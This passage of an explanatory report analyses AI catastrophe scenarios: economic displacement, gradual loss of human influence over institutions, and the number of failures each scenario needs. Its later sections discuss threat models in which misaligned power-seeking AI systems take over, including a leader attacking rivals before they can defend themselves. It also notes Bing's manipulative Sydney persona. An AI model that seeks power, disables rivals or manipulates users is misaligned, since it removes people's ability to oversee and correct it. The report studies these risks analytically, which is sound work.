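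AI labour is also easier to scale than human labour. An employer that needs a hundred more accountants has to find people who have trained for years, whereas a firm with one AI system that can do accounts needs only more computing power to run copies of it. The copies can work without rest anywhere in the world. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer firms that can grow without hiring.

Governance gaps can make AI cheaper for a firm even when it is not cheaper for society. Firms that employ people must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions, but they face few equivalent costs when they use AI. If a worker earns $100 a day and the employer owes another $30 in contributions, the firm saves $10 a day by using an AI system that costs $120, even though the worker would be cheaper without the contributions. Governments could close this gap by changing taxes.

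The fourth pressure, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, can start before AI is able to do the work. A student who expects AI to take over translation won't spend five years learning it, and an agency with the same expectation won't train juniors. Ten years later there may be too few experienced translators, so the agency will need AI even if it translates worse than they would have. Firms and students can all react to the same forecast, so even a wrong one could cause a correlated failure. Lost skills are also slow to rebuild, which makes this pressure harder to reverse than the others.

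### Whether new work appears

Earlier machines also destroyed jobs, and people moved into new ones. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French treasury paper, explains that AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but can also make workers more productive and so increase demand for them. According to the paper, it is too early to tell from the evidence which effect is larger.

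*Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. Much of the growth would be in healthcare, construction and management. Roughly 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) might have to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

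Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the historical pattern will continue. When looms automated weaving, weavers could learn work that looms couldn't do. If AI can do almost any cognitive task, it can also do most new tasks. Even if new work appears, human employment will therefore depend on whether there is enough work that people do better or more cheaply than AI. AI might take over management, for example, which is one of McKinsey's growing occupations.

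A standard reply from economics is that people can find work even if AI is better at everything, because AI's time is limited and its owners will use it where it is most valuable. But this doesn't guarantee a living wage. If another hour of AI work costs $1, nobody will pay a person much more than $1 for the same work. People would then depend on jobs where customers want a human, or on robots remaining expensive.

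### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. The two figures can't be added together, because one measures income and the other spending, but both show how much the economy still depends on people, who do most of the work and whose demand determines most of what firms produce.

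If wages disappeared, people could live on investments or public payments. Suppose national income is 100, of which 60 is wages, and ignore households' other income. AI then triples national income to 300, while wages fall to 30. A tax of 10% of national income would raise 30, and paying that to households would bring their income back to 60. Fast growth therefore makes redistribution much more affordable.

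If people's share of national income fell from 60% to 20%, they might stay prosperous but would have less and less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. GDP would still be strong, but a growing share of it would go to things like computing centres that serve AI systems.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AI companies might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If the price of necessities such as food and housing tripled in the example, an income of 60 would buy only as much of them as 20 did before. Entertainment might still be almost free, because mental work would be cheap.

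Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, because people with a small share of the economy are in a weak position to defend that share. Whether relative disempowerment is a catastrophe by itself depends partly on values. It could be welcome to someone who cares mainly about living standards, but not to someone who cares about humanity's ability to choose its future.

### Rentier states and the intelligence curse

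Public payments last only as long as governments are willing to make them. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states can be less responsive to their citizens. People who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

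Other states have had to bargain with their citizens because they needed educated workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. This gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, and governments could also automate their armies and police, those reasons would weaken. Redistribution would then, as a side effect, shift economic leverage from citizens to the state.

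Drago and Laine (2025), in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument about companies as well as governments. The title refers to the "resource curse", in which some countries rich in oil or minerals tend to neglect their people. They argue that powerful institutions invest in ordinary people largely because those people produce profits and taxes, and that AI able to do their work would remove this incentive. They expect companies to automate from the bottom up, first by hiring fewer juniors and then by cutting one level of staff after another.

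Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its voters have kept control of the money. This suggests that the strength of a country's institutions before the wealth arrives matters most. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so it doesn't show how a democracy would behave if it needed neither.

The example of pensioners is a better objection. Most do no paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and because others care about them. The best reply is that workers pay for pensions and expect to receive them later, so pensioners have allies whose labour the state needs. Nobody knows whether votes alone would protect a whole population without such allies. If they wouldn't, governments have to secure people's incomes before AI takes over most work, because people's bargaining power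 will shrink as that happens.

Some proposals try to keep workers' bargaining power. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, thinks full employment should come before cash payments. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Workers in these jobs could strike, unlike people who live on cash payments. But if the state paid their wages out of taxes on AI, it could still decide it no longer wanted their services.

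### Employment data from 2026

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from ADP, a US payroll company. They followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed jobs is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed jobs.

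Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment in this age group has fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others. The ratio of 0.89 to 1.10 is 0.81, which gives the 19% gap. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of those jobs have disappeared.

The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, as Drago and Laine would predict. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and the gap remains when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

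Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had argued that AI was the wrong explanation for an earlier version of the findings. The gap has kept widening since then, long after interest rates peaked. This makes interest rates a less convincing explanation but doesn't prove that AI is responsible.

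Employment in the sample across all ages rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The study is therefore good evidence of trouble for one group of workers, but evidence against displacement across the US economy up to June 2026.

The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, covered a broader group in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, written with RAISE US. Irwin and Brown report that its researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment, which would have led to about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

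The shortfall is about 4.5% of expected white-collar jobs and about 1% of all US jobs. It is calculated on the assumption that growth would otherwise have followed its earlier trend. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. This is weaker evidence about AI than the payroll study, which had a comparison group, although a fall in the actual number of white-collar jobs is harder to dismiss than a shortfall from a trend.

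*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combined French administrative records of hiring and departures with a survey of firms' use of AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that, among people aged 21 to 29, hires on permanent contracts fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed between November 2022 and March 2026. The difference is a loss of opportunity for people looking for a first permanent job, but departures also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively.

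If 100 young people used to join the exposed occupations each year and 100 used to leave, 72 now join and 77 leave. The number of young workers in these occupations therefore shrinks by 5 a year, rather than the 28 it would shrink by if only hiring had fallen. Some of the fall in hiring may result from the fall in departures, since firms have fewer vacancies to fill. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

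Canadian data give even less evidence that AI is displacing workers. The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The study could not separate AI's influence from the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes and trade tensions with the United States. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that hiring has slowed regardless of exposure, and that almost 90% of Canadian firms that adopted AI report no change in employment. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

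None of these countries is close to the threshold. But steady employment is only limited reassurance about the future, because in Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages grow while AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse before AI can do everything. Better warning signs would be a lasting fall in labour's share of GDP, job losses among experienced workers, or displaced people who can't find work in less exposed occupations. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital.

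### Whether one country can protect more than its own people

A country could require firms to keep human workers. It would probably need tariffs too, because its products would cost more than those of countries that had automated. It would also fall behind if AI made the others grow much faster. If two economies started at equal size and one grew at 2% a year while the other grew at 10%, the slower one would be less than a quarter the size of the faster one after twenty years. People in the country that kept human workers would still have jobs, but the country would have much less influence, and rivals might be able to force it to change its policy.

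Sharing the gains avoids much of this problem, because the country can automate as fast as any other and pay its people from the proceeds. But this protects them only while the government keeps paying, and it does not help people in other countries. Countries without large AI companies would find it harder to share the gains, because much of the profit would go to owners abroad.

Neither policy would stop the process in other countries, whose firms would face the same costs and competitors as before. If the catastrophe is nearly all of humanity losing its influence, one small protected country wouldn't prevent it, but a protected country or bloc with a third of the world's people would, for as long as it could withstand more automated rivals.

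A few countries have more leverage. A country that hosts the leading AI developers, or makes chips they can't replace, could tax or restrict AI far beyond its borders. A very large market could put a tariff on imports made almost without human labour, which would give foreign firms a reason to keep some workers. If the largest economies agreed to tax AI work as heavily as human work, firms almost everywhere would have less incentive to replace workers. Countries outside the agreement could still attract firms by taxing AI work less, unless the members also taxed imports from those firms.

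## Gradual loss of human influence over institutions

If the economy no longer needed people's work, they could lose influence over institutions as well as their wages. Governments listen to people partly because they need officials, soldiers and taxpayers, and newspapers and churches depend on people to write, read and believe. AI could remove these needs one at a time, and Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss of influence "gradual disempowerment". It could happen without anyone planning it, and each step may look like an improvement to the people who take it. It becomes a catastrophe when people can no longer steer the economy, culture or the state and have no realistic way to regain that ability.

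### The six claims

Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep these systems serving people. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
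4. The systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in another.
6. If they drift far enough together, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable even to keep themselves alive.

The second claim, that governments are restrained by their need for human staff, is the most original. Suppose a government orders its welfare office to stop paying benefits in a town that voted against it. Some officials will refuse, delay or tell a journalist. No constitution lists this protection, and people rarely notice it because every government so far has needed human staff. Automating the office would remove the protection even if the government never decided to remove it.

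The third claim doesn't automatically follow from the second. A system could stop needing people and still serve them, if laws required it to and somebody could enforce those laws. The argument therefore also depends on deliberate control weakening.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as an evolving system in which ideas, customs and stories compete for attention and the ones that spread best survive. Until now they have needed human carriers, so an idea that ruins its believers tends to die out with them. AI systems can also carry ideas, and they can produce new variants faster than a society learns to recognise the harmful ones.

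Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes three roles that AI could take over: making cultural works, choosing which ones people see, and talking through people's beliefs with them. One of its examples is Sydney, a moody and manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News reports and social media posts about Sydney could become training data for later models, and researchers found it easy to prompt other companies' models to behave like Sydney. Having several companies supply AI may therefore protect culture less than it seems to, because their models learn from the same internet.

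Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, replies in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people would still be the audience. Those who chose harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. This reply is reasonable as long as people have money to spend and agree on what flourishing looks like. Sahoo questions the second condition, since culture shapes what people want. A change in values may be harder to notice than unemployment, because the people affected may feel no loss.

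### Law and administration

Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is. Humans would keep formal sovereignty while AI did much of the work of implementing the law. Laws could become too complex for people to follow unaided, and officials might see human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk.

Suppose an AI system refuses a family's application to build a house, and the family appeals to a human judge. The judge relies on a summary of the planning law written by another copy of the same model. The family can still appeal, but the appeal is no longer an independent check on the AI system's decision.

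Davidson doesn't think handing over decisions is bad in itself. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI system that really valued their interests might govern better. The handover is therefore a gamble on the AI's values. People would be much safer if they could take the decisions back, and the scenario becomes a catastrophe only if they can't.

### Does everything have to fail?

A failure here means that people lose the ability to steer one social system in one country. The scenario seems to need a huge number of failures. The economy, culture and the state all have to drift out of human control, attempts to correct them have to fail, and the same has to happen in most of the world. If each of a country's three systems had an independent 30% chance of drifting this century, the chance of all three drifting would be 2.7%, and the chance of this happening in dozens of countries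 would be negligible.

But Kulveit and colleagues' fifth claim is that the failures aren't independent. Suppose each system still has a 30% chance of drifting on its own, and each system that drifts has some chance of making each healthy one drift too.

| Chance that a drifting system pulls a given healthy one along | Chance that all three drift |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |

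The chance that at least one system drifts by itself is 0.66. If the links are strong enough, a condition that formally needs all three failures is therefore almost as likely to be met as one that needs a single failure.

Companies could provide such a link, because a company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on winning over the public. Friendlier laws and attitudes let it replace more workers, which gives it more money to spend.

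Using one system to correct another can also make the two more dependent on each other. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people are better off for as long as the state keeps paying. Previously, a citizen with no influence over the government could still earn a wage, but now a citizen who loses that influence loses their income too. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. If wages and political influence each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing both would be 1%. Once income depends on political influence, that chance rises to 10%.

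People and organisations that resist handing work to AI may lose their influence. A newspaper that keeps its human writers may lose readers to one that publishes a hundred times as much, and a ministry that reviews every case by hand may lose its responsibilities to a faster one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots can disempower their users, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win because they are faster, but their work doesn't reflect their human members' values, people could start to lose influence while they still hold the jobs.

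These links can also work in people's favour. A healthy state can break up a monopoly, and a free press can expose a corrupt ministry. All three systems start in fairly good condition, so they might keep one another that way. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that AI would make the links work against people instead, but nobody has measured how strong the links are in either direction. How many failures this scenario needs, from one to all, depends largely on that strength.

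### Would the people at the top lose power too?

Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence this way, but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems do what their owners want, income from AI goes to the people who own capital, and the leaders of governments and AI companies keep their positions. A world run by a few people is therefore more likely. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though researchers have solved technical alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

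His main reason is that only a few people would be needed to correct the problem. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and he thinks dozens of people control them. These people would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of the danger, and years to act. They would also meet repeatedly, which makes it easier to keep a bargain, because anyone who cheats can expect the others to retaliate.

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs, so that hundreds of people would have to agree. In his scenario, the AI systems don't seek power, but they use most of the resources they manage for worthless ends. People who deploy them still gain on their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths, because customers prefer flattery and the truth makes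 the companies look bad. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely.

A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could add that leaders may keep their titles but lose their power. The British government still acts in the king's name, although the king decides almost nothing. But kings lost power through open conflict as well as gradually. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and Parliament drove out James II. This history supports the claim that formal power can become empty, but it also suggests that people who are losing power often notice and fight.

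Even if Davidson is right, most of humanity would still have lost its influence. That counts as the same catastrophe if the endpoint is defined as nearly everyone losing influence, but not if it has to be everyone.

### Conflict and reversal

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario leaves out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues as well as Kasirzadeh, whose accumulative scenario ends in a sudden collapse. In his view, feedback in their scenarios only makes things worse, and people passively watch their own decline.

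History suggests they wouldn't. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and an opposing movement of people the industry has pushed aside.

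People also act on what they expect. If a bank's customers believe it will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of losing control to AI could have the opposite effect, leading people to restrict AI before they lose control. Jedlička calls an upheaval of this kind a "social singularity", because expecting a technological turning point changes society before it arrives.

The charge that Kulveit and colleagues consider only reinforcing feedback is a little unfair, because they discuss a tax on AI to support human incomes, which is corrective feedback. They use their argument about shifting the burden to try to explain why it might not last. They also discuss revolution, which they expect automated surveillance and security forces to suppress. But they say much less about how conflict might change the course of events before such forces exist, and Jedlička is right to point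 out this gap.

Defenders can reply that resistance may fail. The machine-breakers didn't stop the spread of machines, and Jedlička says that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that escaping earlier technological traps doesn't guarantee escaping this one. A conflict might even speed up the handover, if frightened governments automated their police or rival states automated their armies.

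Timing probably matters most, because workers' bargaining power shrinks as AI replaces them. Jedlička's mechanisms could stop the scenario if the public notices the danger while strikes and boycotts are still effective, but the scenario's defenders have the better case if people notice only after their labour has stopped mattering.

### What a large holdout would change

Jedlička also expects countries to regulate AI differently. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government tightly controls what AI systems may output. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

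If one major state keeps human judges, human editors and a legislature that understands its own laws, humanity as a whole has not lost its influence, however badly things go elsewhere. That state would also still have people who know how to run institutions and could help other countries rebuild theirs. Its example might matter even more in culture, where people elsewhere may have forgotten what they lost.

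But the holdout would have to last while facing the same growth gap as a country that protected human jobs, as well as pressure from automated armies and from AI-made culture that crosses borders easily. Kulveit and colleagues want international coordination for this reason. A holdout could reduce the disadvantage by using AI heavily in factories and laboratories while keeping people in charge of courts, elections and the army, but countries that automated everything would still put pressure on it.

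The outcome also depends on whether countries that lose human control can regain it. Suppose the world has ten blocs, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of losing human control. If no bloc ever regains it, the probability that all ten have lost it after 200 years is 0.84. If each lost bloc has a 1% chance per year of regaining it, the probability that all ten are without it at that point is only about 0.02. Even occasional recoveries therefore make it much less likely that all ten are without control at once, and a bloc that kept control and helped others recover could protect far more people than its own citizens. This assumes that the blocs fail independently, which they might not if they all bought AI from the same few companies.

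### A simulation that can only decline

Sahoo has also tried to estimate when the loss of human influence would become irreversible. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes institutions that focus on whatever crisis is getting the most attention. They hand more decisions to AI because it responds faster, their experts leave or lose practice, and eventually nobody can challenge the AI's recommendations. Values that people built into the systems years earlier then stay in place even if the public's values change.

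The model tracks human decision-making capacity, C, which is an institution's ability to contest and change what AI recommends:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − α).

D is the share of decisions that people hand to AI, δ is the rate at which this erodes capacity, and α is a further loss that applies only when capacity goes unused. When C falls below a threshold, rebuilding it costs more than institutions are willing to pay, and Sahoo calls the loss irreversible. The last column below is a separate calculation that assumes people hand every decision to AI from the start and never use their own capacity.

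| Assumed rates | Sahoo's time to irreversibility | Time until 10% of capacity is left |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.03, α = 0.02 | 40–50 years | 45 years |
| δ = 0.08, α = 0.09 | 15–20 years | 12 years |
| δ = 0.15, α = 0.15 | 8–12 years | 6.5 years |

Sahoo considers the existence of a point of no return robust because it appears in all three cases. But all three use the same equation, in which capacity can never rise. As long as people keep handing over a steady share of decisions, capacity will eventually fall below any threshold above zero, and the rates affect only when this happens.

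The equation has no term for training new staff, hiring experts or taking decisions back. If institutions rebuilt 5% of their missing capacity each year, capacity at the middle rates would settle at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.17), or about 23% of its original level. It would cross a threshold of 30% but never reach one of 10%. Sahoo gives no number for the threshold and no formula for how quickly D grows, so nobody can reproduce the dates from the published equations. The paper also reports that capacity recovers under its most ambitious reforms, but this equation can't produce a recovery.

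The evidence for the rates is also weak. Sahoo bases one of them on the claim that complex mental skills fade by 10–20% a month without practice, citing a paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. A case study of the US budget lists 2007 spending on prevention as $150 billion, or about 86% of all federal spending. That would make the whole budget about $174 billion, but the actual total was about $2.7 trillion.

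The range of 8 to 50 years is therefore not a useful forecast. The model does make one version of the argument precise enough to show that it requires institutions to lose capacity faster than they rebuild it. Sahoo acknowledges that smooth equations leave out sudden political change and that institutions may respond differently from one another. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which also models how people come to depend on AI, makes two testable predictions. People's abilities should drop abruptly once AI performance passes a critical level, and their recovery after the AI is gone should not simply mirror the decline.

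### Measuring human influence

Better forecasts would need data on human influence, but there is no agreed way to measure it. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, which proposes a way to measure power over AI, notes that no combined index tracks how that power is shifting. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the share of popular content that AI creates, and changes in the complexity of laws. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, already collects such indicators.

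Many such indicators measure how much people use AI rather than how much influence they have lost. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, programmers who let AI write all their code haven't necessarily lost any important power. They may be building exactly what they want, only faster. The post suggests adding interviews and other social research to find out whether people have lost power.

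*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets four requirements for a measure of a person's power: it should not depend on guesses about what the person wants, should capture steering rather than luck, should have meaningful values at zero and one, and should show how much power the person has lost. One well-known measure averages the best results a person could achieve across many possible goals. It would give a high score to someone who receives rewards whatever they do, even though they steer nothing. The same would apply to citizens who received a generous income however they voted.

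*Memetic Capture* proposes an index for culture. It combines the human share of cultural production, the human share of decisions about what people see, the amount of contact people have with other people, and the diversity of AI-made culture:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity,

where the weights add up to 1. A weighted average can hide a collapse. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.5 on everything gets the same result as one that scores 0.9 on two parts and 0.1 on the others. Regulators would step in if any part fell by more than a set amount within a year, which suits a sudden change better than a gradual one. If the limit were five percentage points, a fall of four points a year would take away forty points in a decade without ever triggering a review.

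It also matters whose influence is measured. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They stress that one group can have control while another has lost it, and that people can lose control of small matters and keep control of large ones. A national average could stay level while power moved from voters to a few executives, which is the outcome Davidson expects.

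### Recognising the point of no return

Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of permanent disempowerment depends on both how much influence people have today and whether they could regain what they have lost. Even a perfect measure of today's influence wouldn't show whether they could regain it. A country one election away from recovery could score lower than a country that can now only decline.

Delay makes this worse. Suppose human influence, scored out of 100, falls by three points a year, official statistics appear two years late, and a new law takes five years to work. To stop the fall at the threshold, governments would have to act when the published figures were still 21 points above it, and nobody knows where it is. Fujimoto and Benz warn that small losses of control may go undetected until people have given up their authority, but hope that long-term statistical studies could reveal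 the trend before the worst effects.

*The enrichment paradox* suggests looking for signs that often come before tipping points in other complex systems, such as slower recovery from small disturbances and larger swings. For example, one could record how long a tax office takes to resume work after its AI fails, and whether that time grows each year. The paper also recommends "fire drills" in which people work without AI, since they get no practice if the AI never fails. A court might decide a sample of cases without AI every year.

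Sahoo would also track how often people challenge AI decisions, but a falling number is hard to interpret. It could mean that the decisions have improved, or that people have given up or no longer understand the decisions. Cultural change is similarly hard to interpret, because people may report that they are content whether their values have drifted or they have freely changed their minds. Tracking whether well-founded challenges still succeed would be more informative.

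A drill also tests only whether people have the skills to work without the AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) distinguishes the technical ability to stop an AI system from having identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to order a stop. Officials might be able to run a ministry by hand, yet nobody might have the power to make that happen against the wishes of the companies and departments that benefit from the AI. The most direct test of that power would be to reverse an important decision that those organisations wanted to keep, but a country that waits too long to try may be unable to do it.

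## What determines how many failures a scenario needs

The table compares the eight scenarios. As before, k is the number of failures that is enough to cause the catastrophe.

| Scenario | Unit of failure | Condition | What lowers k | What raises k | Effect of correlated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon built with a model's help | A model attackers can use, then each later barrier | Any failure for access, all later barriers for the attack | One model that helps with several barriers | DNA screening, disease surveillance | Lowers risk between models, raises it between barriers |
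| Takeover by one AI system | A developer or its AI system | Any failure | Already 1 | Defences that can stop any single system | Lowers risk |
| Layered safeguards | A safeguard | All fail | Fewer layers, or copies of one layer | Layers that work in different ways | Raises risk, often enormously |
| Takeover by many AI systems | An AI agent, weighted by its power | Threshold | More dependence on AI | Systems people can run without AI | Usually raises risk |
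| Seizure of power by a small group | A person or AI system that goes along with the plot | Threshold | Obedient AI that replaces soldiers and officials | Orders that need approval from several institutions | Raises risk |
| Cascading breakdown | A component or sector | Threshold that moves | Less spare capacity | More spare capacity | Raises risk while there is slack, lowers it once one failure is enough |
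| Economic displacement | A firm, weighted by its workforce | High threshold, and new work and public support must also fail | Fewer jobs for displaced workers to move into | More jobs that only people can do | Raises risk |
| Loss of influence over institutions | A social system in one country | Close to all | Links through which one failing system drags down others | Countries that keep people in charge and help others recover | Raises risk strongly |

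Layered safeguards have their own row but are also part of most other rows, because a developer or country usually fails only when several of its protections fail.

### What sets k

The rows differ most in whether working units can make up for a failed one. If one developer agrees to help an attacker, nine others that refuse can't make up for it, so one failure is enough. One working safeguard can make up for all the broken ones, so every safeguard has to fail. In the threshold cases, working units can compensate up to a point. For example, other employers can hire the staff that one firm dismisses, but not if most firms are dismissing staff.

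The number of failures needed also depends on how much damage each one does. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares two imaginary inventions, each of which a semi-skilled team of five could use after a year's work. One produces a single small nuclear bomb, and most cities would probably survive its invention. The other produces a biological agent that kills billions after one release, and civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. It would take many bombs to do as much damage as one release of the agent.

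Failures can also weaken the defences against later ones. Suppose each failure does an amount of harm d, society can absorb a total of D, and each failure lowers that limit by e. After j failures the harm is jd and the limit is D − je, so

k = ⌊D/(d + e)⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If D is 10, d is 3 and failures don't affect the defences, k is 4. If each failure also lowers the limit by 3, k falls to 2. If d alone is greater than D, one failure is enough.

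Two factors can make each other worse without a catastrophe needing both. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors into one risk score, because a zero for any of them would make the score zero. Yet an AI system with no access to outside tools can still do harm through people who act on its answers.

### How easily failures reach k

Two scenarios that need the same number of failures, k, can carry very different risks if their failures last for different lengths of time. If people repair failed units quickly, reaching k = 3 takes three failures close together, but without repair, three failures years apart are enough. Containing escaped AI agents sooner, or helping a bloc regain human control, can therefore greatly lower the risk.

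Rapid change in AI makes problems harder to fix in time. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the time between important changes in deployed AI with the time people need to assess each change and respond. If changes come faster than people can respond, unsolved problems can pile up. This isn't inevitable, they point out, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, and a developer can delay a release until its safeguards are ready.

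Shared causes also don't change k, the number of failures a scenario needs, but they change how often that many failures happen. They matter most in the lower rows of the table, where many firms face the same prices and many governments might buy the same AI. For these scenarios, multiplying the probabilities of the required failures will almost always underestimate the risk.

### A takeover that changes class

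A scenario can move from one condition to another as technology and defences change. According to Bostrom, many nuclear strategists believe that missile submarines made the Cold War standoff between the superpowers more stable, because neither side could destroy the other's whole arsenal in a surprise attack. An easy way to track submarines could have given one frightened government a reason to strike first.

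For AI, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, ask when the first power-seeking AI system able to improve itself could disable all its rivals. Their draft paper compares three times: A, the time the leading system needs to prepare an attack; D, the time the next system needs to prepare a defence; and L, how far the next system lags behind. The leader wins outright if

A < L + D.

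In one example, with time measured in days, an attack needs about 30 days, while a defence needs 3 days after a lag of 15. The defence is ready on day 18, before the attack. Even with a few days' uncertainty in each figure, the leader has about a 0.3% chance of winning outright. If the attack needed 10 days, or the lag were 60, the leader would attack first.

Suppose there are nine such systems, and each independently has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If any misaligned system could take over alone, the risk of a takeover would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 0.61. Now suppose people improve their defences and shorten the lag between systems until a takeover needs five misaligned systems together. The risk drops to about 0.0009, although each system is still just as likely to be misaligned.

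Most of that protection can disappear without any change in alignment. If governments give these systems so much control over armies and power grids that two are enough for a takeover, the risk rises to 0.23. If one system then learns to attack before the others can defend themselves, one failure is enough and the risk returns to 0.61. If a shared training flaw means that either all nine are misaligned or none are, the risk is 0.10 whether a takeover needs one system, two or five.

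When k = 1, a well-aligned leader might disable its misaligned rivals. Only the leader's alignment would then matter, and the risk would be 0.10 instead of 0.61. Whether more developers add risk therefore depends partly on whether a safe system that arrives first would stop later ones, and on whether anyone should want it to have that power.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity is probably safer with several powerful systems than with one. They illustrate this with nine systems that each have only a 10% chance of being aligned. Whether nine are safer than one then depends on how many aligned allies people need. If people need five, they survive less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% with a single system. If they need only one, they survive 61% of the time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that people could die in a war between the systems.

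Nobody knows the real values of A, D and L. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that defence may take longer than attack, at least in computer security when both sides invest little. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker finds one at random. A defender who has fixed ten of them stops the attack 10% of the time, and one who has fixed 95 stops it 95% of the time. Large investments in defence could therefore matter much more than small ones, especially against an attacker who looks for several flaws.

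### Bostrom's four types

Bostrom's paper is about inventions that would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments gained much stronger powers of policing and international cooperation. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He describes four types of vulnerability:

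- Type-1: mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it.
- Type-2a: powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so.
- Type-2b: a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the total is devastating.
- Type-0: a technology has a hidden danger, and people who would have cooperated well go ahead with it by mistake.

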